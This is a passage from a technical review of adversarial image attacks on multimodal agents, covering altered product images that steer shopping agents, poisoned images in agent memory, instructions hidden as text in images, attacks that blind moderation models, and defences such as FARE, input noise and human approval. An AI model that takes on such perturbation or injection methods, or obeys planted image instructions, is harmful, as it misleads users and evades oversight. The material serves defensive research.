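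In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026), an agent had to buy the cheaper of two products in 200 simulated scenarios, and an attacker altered the image of the expensive one. With full access to the model, the attacker made two agents choose the expensive product in 82 and 79 percent of scenarios, compared with 4 percent without an attack. Images computed on two open models worked 35 to 41 percent of the time on three commercial models from 2024. But the attacker also knew the screen layout, and the commercial models had to make only a single choice from a screenshot. Qian and Kang warn against reading the results as success rates for live shops.

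Both attacks use the language model's gradients. It is less clear how well a seller could do with an encoder alone. Seip and Hein tested an earlier method that uses a public CLIP encoder to match the product image to a text description, and the selection rate stayed at 19.7 percent. This result does not settle the question, because the method used neither the victim's own encoder nor a target image.

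Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues got a very different result with public CLIP encoders and a picture as the target. They altered a photograph of a $50 watch to match a Rolex and showed it next to a $440 watch. Every model they tested had preferred the $440 watch before the change and switched to the $50 one after it. They also replaced one product image in a screenshot of Amazon search results with a picture of a candy watch altered to match an Apple Watch, and the browser agent ChatGPT Atlas recommended the candy.

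These are individual examples, so they do not give a success rate. They suggest that a seller without the model's weights would do better to make the product resemble a better one than to try to control the agent's choice directly. A good test would repeat Seip and Hein's experiment with this approach, once on the victim's own encoder and once on public surrogates.

### Altered images in an agent's memory

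An image that an agent stores can affect answers for much longer than a misread product image, which affects one purchase. Some agents save the text and images of past conversations, convert each exchange into a vector, and retrieve the entries closest to each new question. The language model then treats those entries as a record of what happened.

LUCID, the attack in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, exploits this with images computed on three public CLIP encoders at a budget of 16/255. The paper tests five memory systems on a benchmark of long conversations, with GPT-4o writing the answers. In what the paper calls memory poisoning, the user has already described an event in text, and the attacker changes only the accompanying image. In memory injection, the altered image arrives with a neutral message on a new topic, so nothing in memory contradicts it. All figures in the table are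 percentages.

| Memory system | Poisoning success | Poisoned image retrieved | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUGUSTUS | 48.3 | 54.4 | 43.8 |
| MuRAG | 81.5 | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| Mem0 | 61.8 | 69.5 | 37.5 |
| NGMemory | 37.2 | 41.9 | 81.3 |
| UniversalRAG | 79.3 | 89.2 | 56.3 |

The paper gives average success rates of 61.6 percent for poisoning and 58.4 percent for injection.

The poisoning success rate is probably misleading. The researchers count an attack as successful when the reply resembles the attacker's target picture, but the rate seems mostly to measure whether the system retrieved the altered image. In all five systems, it is eight ninths of the retrieval rate, and the ratio would be unlikely to stay the same across different systems if the measure depended on what the agent wrote. The fall in the number of correct answers, only about 17 percent, is a better guide to the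 harm. The researchers explain that the agent could often recover the right answer from the text of the conversation.

Injection has a stricter success criterion because the reply must contain the false claim. Every rate in the injection column is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests a sample of only 16 questions per system. One answer would then change a rate by about six percentage points. On average, the altered images worked as well as the real target pictures, so when the attack failed, the obstacle was probably the memory system or the language model, and a stronger perturbation might not have helped. Injection hardly affected answers on other topics, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

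The researchers call LUCID strictly black-box, but it uses information that a real attacker would rarely have. It chooses a target picture by scoring candidates against the question the user will later ask and its correct answer, both of which an outsider would have to guess.

Two of the three suggested routes into memory also require a lot of access, either through a compromised image host or through malicious software between the camera and the agent. Someone with that much access could do plenty of harm without perturbations. In the third route, which is more plausible, the attacker puts the altered image on a web page and waits for an agent to save it.

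### Readable instructions as a simpler attack

Critics of adversarial-example research have long objected that real attackers have easier options. For example, a seller could write "Choose this product" on a product photo. An attacker who wants an agent to run a command could put the command in an image as text, which requires no gradients, graphics card or knowledge of the encoder.

Both shopping studies included this comparison. The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's product, in percent.

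| Method | Seip and Hein, four open models | Qian and Kang, open agent | Qian and Kang, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Readable text on the image | 35.5 | 32 | 19 |
| Pop-up | not tested | 45 | 22 |
| Perturbation | 83.7 | 82 | 41 |

The perturbations outperformed the text every time, but the comparison was uneven. The perturbations came from long optimization runs, with full access to the model in two of the three columns, while the text was a short fixed phrase that nobody had tuned. An attacker who tried fifty sentences might do much better than 35 percent. A seller might also gain a lot just by taking a better photograph, since the agents in Seip and Hein's shop consistently favoured some unaltered products and avoided others.

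Text in an image is the better choice for an attacker who wants a particular action. An attacker with only the encoder cannot reliably make a model write a chosen command, but can put the command in an image as text, which most models can read. DeepKeep, which sells AI security products, claims to have done this with hidden text, according to the trade news site IT-Online. It says it placed instructions in images in a public code repository, in white text on a white background or in distorted lettering. In its account, when a developer asked a model for a simple web page, the model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep says models from OpenAI and Anthropic were susceptible but gives no success rates, so its account is evidence that the attack is possible, but not that it is reliable.

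Readable text and perturbations leave different traces. Readable text stays in the image, where a shop's staff or text-recognition software can find it, and a seller would struggle to give an innocent explanation for it. DeepKeep's claim suggests that attackers can hide text from some scanners, but anyone who finds it can still see what it was for. A perturbation leaves faint noise that could pass for poor image quality. The clearest sign of it is a model reply that does not fit the picture.

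Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue that this matters most when people look at the same image as the model. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a news photograph is genuine would notice instructions written across it. If the photograph instead carries a faint perturbation, it looks ordinary, and the person has no obvious reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. Text therefore suits attackers who want to give an agent orders, but a perturbation is the better choice when the image has to look normal to people. The researchers say real perturbation attacks of this kind may start to appear, but they do not report any.

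### What lab tests leave out

An attacker's image may pass through several programs that change it before it reaches the encoder, most commonly by resizing it. Suppose a website halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. If the attacker has shifted the four values in a block by +4, −4, +4 and −4, the average shift is zero and the perturbation disappears, whereas it survives if all four shifted by +4. An attacker can include the resizing step in the gradient computation only if they know which sizes the website and the product use.

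JPEG compression has a similar effect because it discards fine detail. In Qian and Kang's tests, compression at a quality setting of 50 reduced the attack's success rate from 82 to 72 percent. At a setting of 25, far harsher than most websites use, the success rate of LUCID's injection attack on GPT-4o-mini fell from 35.9 to 18.8 percent. Seip and Hein also found large reductions, but recovered much of the loss by including JPEG compression in the optimization. A test that compresses images only after the attack is finished therefore measures the success of attackers who don't account for compression.

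Placement also matters because an advertiser or seller controls only part of an agent's screen. When NVIDIA's researchers optimized a patch that covered part of an image, it worked only if its position was almost exact, and changes in lighting or camera noise could break it. Averaging over random positions and brightness levels makes such patches more robust. Seip and Hein similarly average over grid positions, although a screenshot has no shadows or camera noise.

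Most tests use ordinary photographs, but many agents mainly process text-heavy documents and screenshots. When Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked on several models when they altered the whole screenshot, including the text. Even then, when they asked one model what the article said about the person, it read the headline correctly. Success rates for photographs may therefore overstate the danger to systems that mainly read text.

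People may also notice attacks that software misses. The same researchers say that their perturbations can be visible in high-resolution images even at 4/255 or 8/255. The chatbot's reply can also reveal an attack. When they altered a photograph of worn, unbranded shoes to match Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended the shoes and called them Air Jordans. An attacker who writes the prompt can avoid this by asking for a one-sentence answer, but a third party who doesn't write the prompt cannot.

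Both shopping studies count a selection as a success, whether or not the user would have paid for the item. Many users who asked for the cheapest item would reject one that costs $499. They would be much less likely to question a T-shirt that meets all their requirements, so human approval offers the least protection in the situation that Seip and Hein tested.

Lab tests can also understate the risk, because they usually count every attempt. A real attacker can try many versions on a private account and publish only one that works. In the experiments by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, the lowest success rate for making a model mistake one public figure for another chosen one was 22 percent. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is:

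1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92 percent

Attempts with similar images are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower. The attacker also needs access to the same model, and the published image has to go through the same resizing and compression as the test image. A seller can often meet both conditions by uploading a listing and asking the shopping agent about it.

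## Defending the encoder, and what that costs

The standard defence against perturbations is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks each training image and then adjusts the model to handle the attacked version correctly. Most of the compute goes into the attacks, so a developer who computes them through the encoder alone saves as much compute as an attacker does.

### Ten attack steps per training image

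One attack step takes 4N operations per token, and one update of the weights takes 6N. With ten attack steps per image, the total is:

10 × 4N + 6N = 46N

That is nearly eight times as much compute as ordinary training. For LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder, it comes to about 8 trillion operations per image. If the gradients pass through the whole model, the ten attack steps take about 180 trillion operations and the update takes another 18 trillion, even if the developer changes only the encoder's weights. The whole-model version needs about 25 times as much compute as the encoder-only version. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has a large encoder and a small language model, the factor would be only about two.

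The usual method for training a robust encoder makes two passes through ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images. On a card that sustains 80 trillion operations per second, this would take about three days if the training ran through only LLaVA's encoder, and ten weeks if it ran through all of LLaVA. An attack on one image still takes far less compute than even the shorter training run. With the same three days of compute, an attacker could run a 100-step encoder-only attack on nearly 300,000 images.

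### TeCoA and FARE

Ordinary adversarial training on class labels breaks the match between images and text that CLIP learned in its original training, according to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences. TeCoA, by Mao and colleagues, was the first method to address this. It keeps CLIP's text encoder fixed and uses it to turn a phrase for each ImageNet class, such as "A photo of a dog", into a vector. It then trains the image encoder to make attacked images match the vector for their correct class.

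*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with TeCoA. TeCoA protects the match between image and text only for ImageNet's classes, so features for anything else can drift. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a feature vector, but a multimodal model's projector receives the full vector, including its length.

Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It trains a copy of CLIP to minimize:

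the largest value, over all δ within the budget, of ‖f_new(image + δ) − f_CLIP(image)‖²

The new encoder's features for an attacked image should stay close to the original encoder's features for the clean one. The projector and language model then receive roughly the same input as before, so a developer can swap FARE into a finished model without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. They estimate that training FARE takes about 0.2 percent of the compute used to train CLIP. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since 2.6 million images at eight times the usual compute per image are equivalent to about 20 million, and CLIP's training processed 12.8 billion.

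The ensemble attack used to test the encoders takes gradients through the whole model and uses several correct answers per image. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores with and without an attack at 4/255. The budget after each encoder's name is the one used in its training.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
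| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 24.1 | 8.8 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 20.7 | 9.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 10.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE trained at 4/255 lowers the clean caption score from 115.5 to 102.4, and TeCoA lowers it to 88.3. Performance drops most on reading text. With FARE, LLaVA loses a quarter of its clean TextVQA accuracy, a serious loss for an agent that works from screenshots and documents. The defense reduces accuracy for every user on all images, although few of those images will carry a perturbation.

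The protection is also partial, since the attack still removes 60 percent of FARE's caption score. Protection against targeted attacks holds only near the training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues report full robustness at 4/255 for encoders trained at that budget, and conclude that stealthy attacks by third parties are no longer possible. But Malik and colleagues ran 10,000-step targeted attacks at 8/255, and most of them succeeded against FARE.

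Later methods outperform both encoders in image classification. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), average accuracy under attack on 15 datasets is 37.6 percent for TeCoA, 37.2 percent for FARE and 43.9 percent for the best new variant. CARE, the method in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026), combines the two kinds of training and beats TeCoA by almost 3 points and FARE by nearly 8 at 4/255. But classification uses the class token, so these gains may not carry over to models that read patch tokens.

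### Encoder-only attacks on robust encoders

The same mismatch affects FARE. According to Mei and colleagues, the attack used in FARE's training targets the class token, so the patch tokens become more stable only as a side effect.

At 8/255, VEAttack lowers the caption scores of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo to below 4 when they use ordinary CLIP. Under the same attack, LLaVA scores 25.3 with TeCoA and 48.6 with FARE. OpenFlamingo's score falls from 66.9 to 20.8 with TeCoA and from 74.1 to 36.4 with FARE.

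The figure of 48.6 overstates FARE's robustness. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on TeCoA, at the same budget, that lowered the score of LLaVA with FARE to 25.1. The attack on FARE itself therefore missed much more damaging perturbations within its budget, which an attacker can find by downloading a second public encoder.

PA-Attack adds prototypes and attention weights to VEAttack and does more damage to both encoders. The table compares it with VEAttack and the full-model ensemble attack at 4/255.

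| Dataset and encoder | No attack | VEAttack | PA-Attack | Ensemble, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, TeCoA | 88.3 | 43.9 | 25.8 | 35.3 |
| COCO, FARE | 102.4 | 51.1 | 47.5 | 40.9 |
| Flickr30k, TeCoA | 48.6 | 24.2 | 15.1 | 19.5 |
| Flickr30k, FARE | 61.6 | 34.1 | 30.7 | 22.8 |
| TextVQA, TeCoA | 20.7 | 16.5 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| TextVQA, FARE | 27.6 | 22.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 |

Mei and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for the two encoder-only attacks. It was probably 4/255 or less, because VEAttack does more damage to TeCoA at 8/255. If so, PA-Attack damages TeCoA's captions more than the strongest full-model attack in the table does. A developer who tests a robust encoder only with full-model attacks could overestimate its robustness.

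### Building the model around a robust encoder

Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the encoder's features close to CLIP's, which is FARE's main convenience, also limits how robust the encoder can become. They dropped that requirement and used encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially from the start on image–caption pairs collected from the web. An existing projector doesn't work with these encoders' features, so Malik and colleagues repeated LLaVA's training for each encoder, first training a new projector and then training the projector and language model together to follow instructions.

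To avoid doing this for every candidate encoder, they first fitted a single matrix that translates an encoder's features into CLIP's, and measured how well the translated features classified attacked images. Encoders adversarially trained on captions did well, while those adversarially trained only on ImageNet labels did poorly. The one ImageNet-trained encoder that Malik and colleagues built into LLaVA also did poorly there.

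The table gives average scores on two caption datasets and average accuracy on four question sets. The 4/255 columns use APGD with one correct answer, and the 8/255 columns use the stronger ensemble attack. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same size and design as LLaVA's usual CLIP encoder.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
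|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, with adversarial training of the later parts | 54.8 | 3.3 | below 1 | 36.6 | 8.4 | below 1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, robust on ImageNet labels only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 26.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the later parts | 92.1 | 81.2 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 | 30.2 |

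Under the strongest attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE by 28 points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering. It also loses less performance on clean images, about 4 points on captioning compared with FARE's 13.

Most of this advantage probably comes from the encoder's own training, though Malik and colleagues describe it as an advantage of end-to-end training over plug-in encoders. The ViT-B/16 encoder went through the same LLaVA training and did worse than FARE, although it is also a smaller network. A developer starting a new model can use the better encoder with little extra work, since its weights are public and the model needs multimodal training anyway. A developer with a finished product would have to repeat that training to use the better encoder, but not to use FARE.

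They also tried adversarial training on the later parts of the model. During instruction training, they attacked each image through the whole model for three steps and trained the projector and language model on the result. By the arithmetic above, this takes about three times as much compute as ordinary instruction training. Using five attack steps instead of three gave slightly worse results.

With ordinary CLIP, this lowered the model's clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and added no robustness, probably because the encoder stayed frozen. The encoder's features for an attacked image contain little usable information, so training the language model to give the correct answer anyway teaches it to rely less on images. The result therefore does not rule out adversarial training of the whole model, including CLIP.

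When it started from AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training added 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 percentage points on questions under the ensemble attack. This is a poor trade for captions, where the clean score fell by 4 points, but the gain on questions exceeds the loss of 2.5 points on clean images. Training the encoder as well at this stage reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because it eroded the robustness the encoder already had.

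The robust models also withstood the targeted attacks that broke FARE at 8/255, and produced less toxic text when an attacker paired a perturbed image with a harmful request. They named the main object 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the best of the older robust encoders in a black-box test on 100 images, with perturbations of 16/255 computed on five public encoders. That attack was untargeted and ran for 50 steps, so it is a much easier test than O-Attack, which is targeted at a chosen scene and runs for 300 steps.

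A direct attack on AdvXLCLIP-L's patch tokens would be a useful further test, given how well PA-Attack did against TeCoA. Anyone can run it, because the encoder's weights are public.

### Adding noise before the model sees the image

A service can also defend the encoder without retraining it, by adding random noise to every image just before encoding. An optimized perturbation depends on many pixels having exactly the right values, while the content of a photograph does not. Malik and colleagues found that, in LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, noise raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders and barely changed scores on clean images. Warning the model in the prompt that an image might contain a perturbation made little difference.

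The obvious objection is that an attacker can plan for the noise. Instead of optimizing the loss J for one image, the attacker optimizes its average over many noisy copies:

average over random noise r of J(image + δ + r)

Malik and colleagues also ran this attack, with a noise range that covered the defender's, and the defence still helped considerably. But they warn that it does not hold against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access, and recommend it only when the attacker does not know exactly what the service does to images.

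Attackers who target only the encoder can adapt to noise with less compute than the attackers in that test. On LLaVA, they can average over about 25 noisy copies with the compute needed to run one copy through the full model. O-Attack already averages over random crops and randomly altered encoders, so noise would probably weaken it less than it weakens VEAttack. Adapting has worked against JPEG compression, where Seip and Hein recovered much of their attack's lost success by including compression in the optimization. No one has yet reported testing VEAttack with averaging against a version of LLaVA that adds noise. Until someone does, noise can be considered a low-compute obstacle only to images that attackers prepared without accounting for it.

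### Private encoders and combinations of encoders

A developer can also use an encoder that attackers have no copy of. Malik and colleagues tested how full-model perturbations transfer between versions of LLaVA with different encoders. Perturbations computed with CLIP at 8/255 had almost no effect on the version with AdvXL-H, another encoder with large-scale adversarial training. That version still scored 108.4 on COCO captions. An unrelated private encoder should therefore stop most faint perturbations computed on public encoders, though O-Attack's results on commercial models show that larger perturbations can still succeed.

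Privately fine-tuning a public encoder is cheaper but less secure. FARE, an altered CLIP, seems to resist transferred attacks unless the attacker uses TeCoA, another altered CLIP, as the surrogate. An attacker who suspects that a product contains some robust version of CLIP can spend a few days running each published fine-tuning recipe, then optimize an attack against all the resulting encoders at once.

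Malik and colleagues found that using several encoders in one model is less safe than using one, even though an attacker would seem to have to fool them all. The table gives COCO caption scores under a full-model APGD attack.

| Encoders in the model | No attack | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 |

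Adding CLIP to a robust encoder restores CLIP's clean score, but also nearly all of its vulnerability to attack. The language model presumably learns to rely on CLIP's features because they are more informative on clean images, so the attacker only has to corrupt those features. Combining two robust encoders is hardly better than using one.

### Detection and longer reasoning

The noise experiments suggest a way to detect attacks. With ordinary CLIP, noise moved the features of attacked images much further than those of clean images. A service could encode each upload with and without noise and flag any image whose features change a lot. But an attacker who knows the encoder can add a loss term that penalizes such changes. The check also wouldn't work with the robust model, because noise moved its clean and attacked features by similar amounts.

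A service could instead caption each image with two models that have unrelated encoders and flag any disagreement. This check should catch perturbations that work on only one encoder, but it would often miss O-Attack, which in one example made six commercial models describe the same false market scene.

A service also can't rely on another multimodal model to judge whether an image is safe. Nie and colleagues altered images showing violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking scenes, then asked commercial models to moderate them. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3 to 9.1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7 to 1.0 percent. The models explained their verdicts by describing harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall.

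More reasoning gave no dependable protection either. Nie and colleagues tested both models at five levels of reasoning effort. They suggest that reasoning can amplify the error, and show an image that fooled GPT-5.5 only when the model reasoned. But O-Attack's advantage at high effort was only six points, which could easily be chance if the test used about 100 images. The lack of protection is unsurprising, because the model reasons from the same corrupted features. Reasoning can expose an attack only if traces of the original scene remain, such as the boat on top of a truck full of sheep.

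### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can also assume that the model will sometimes misread an image, and limit the consequences. For example, the software around an agent could require a person's approval before the agent spends money, runs a command or sends a message on the basis of an image from an untrusted source. This rule requires no retraining, and an attacker can't weaken it with a larger perturbation or a better surrogate. But approvals take the user's time, and users who have to approve every action may start doing so without reading.

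Approval works best if the person sees the original image next to the agent's description of it. Even then, it would do little in a case like Seip and Hein's clothing shop, where every product was a valid choice.

Agents can also take facts from sources that a perturbation cannot change. A shopping agent that reads the brand and price from the shop's database has a reason to doubt that a $50 watch is a Rolex. This does not help if the seller also controls the database entry. In the memory experiments, agents often recovered the right answer from the user's own text after an attacker altered the accompanying image. Recording where each stored image came from would let the software give the user's text priority. But when the false claim was about a new topic, the memory held no text to contradict it.

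None of these limits helps when the answer itself is harmful. If a chatbot mistakes an acne drug for a prenatal supplement and calls it safe in pregnancy, it has taken no action that the software could block. To guard against this, the developer needs a more robust encoder or a rule that stops the chatbot from identifying medicines from a photograph alone.
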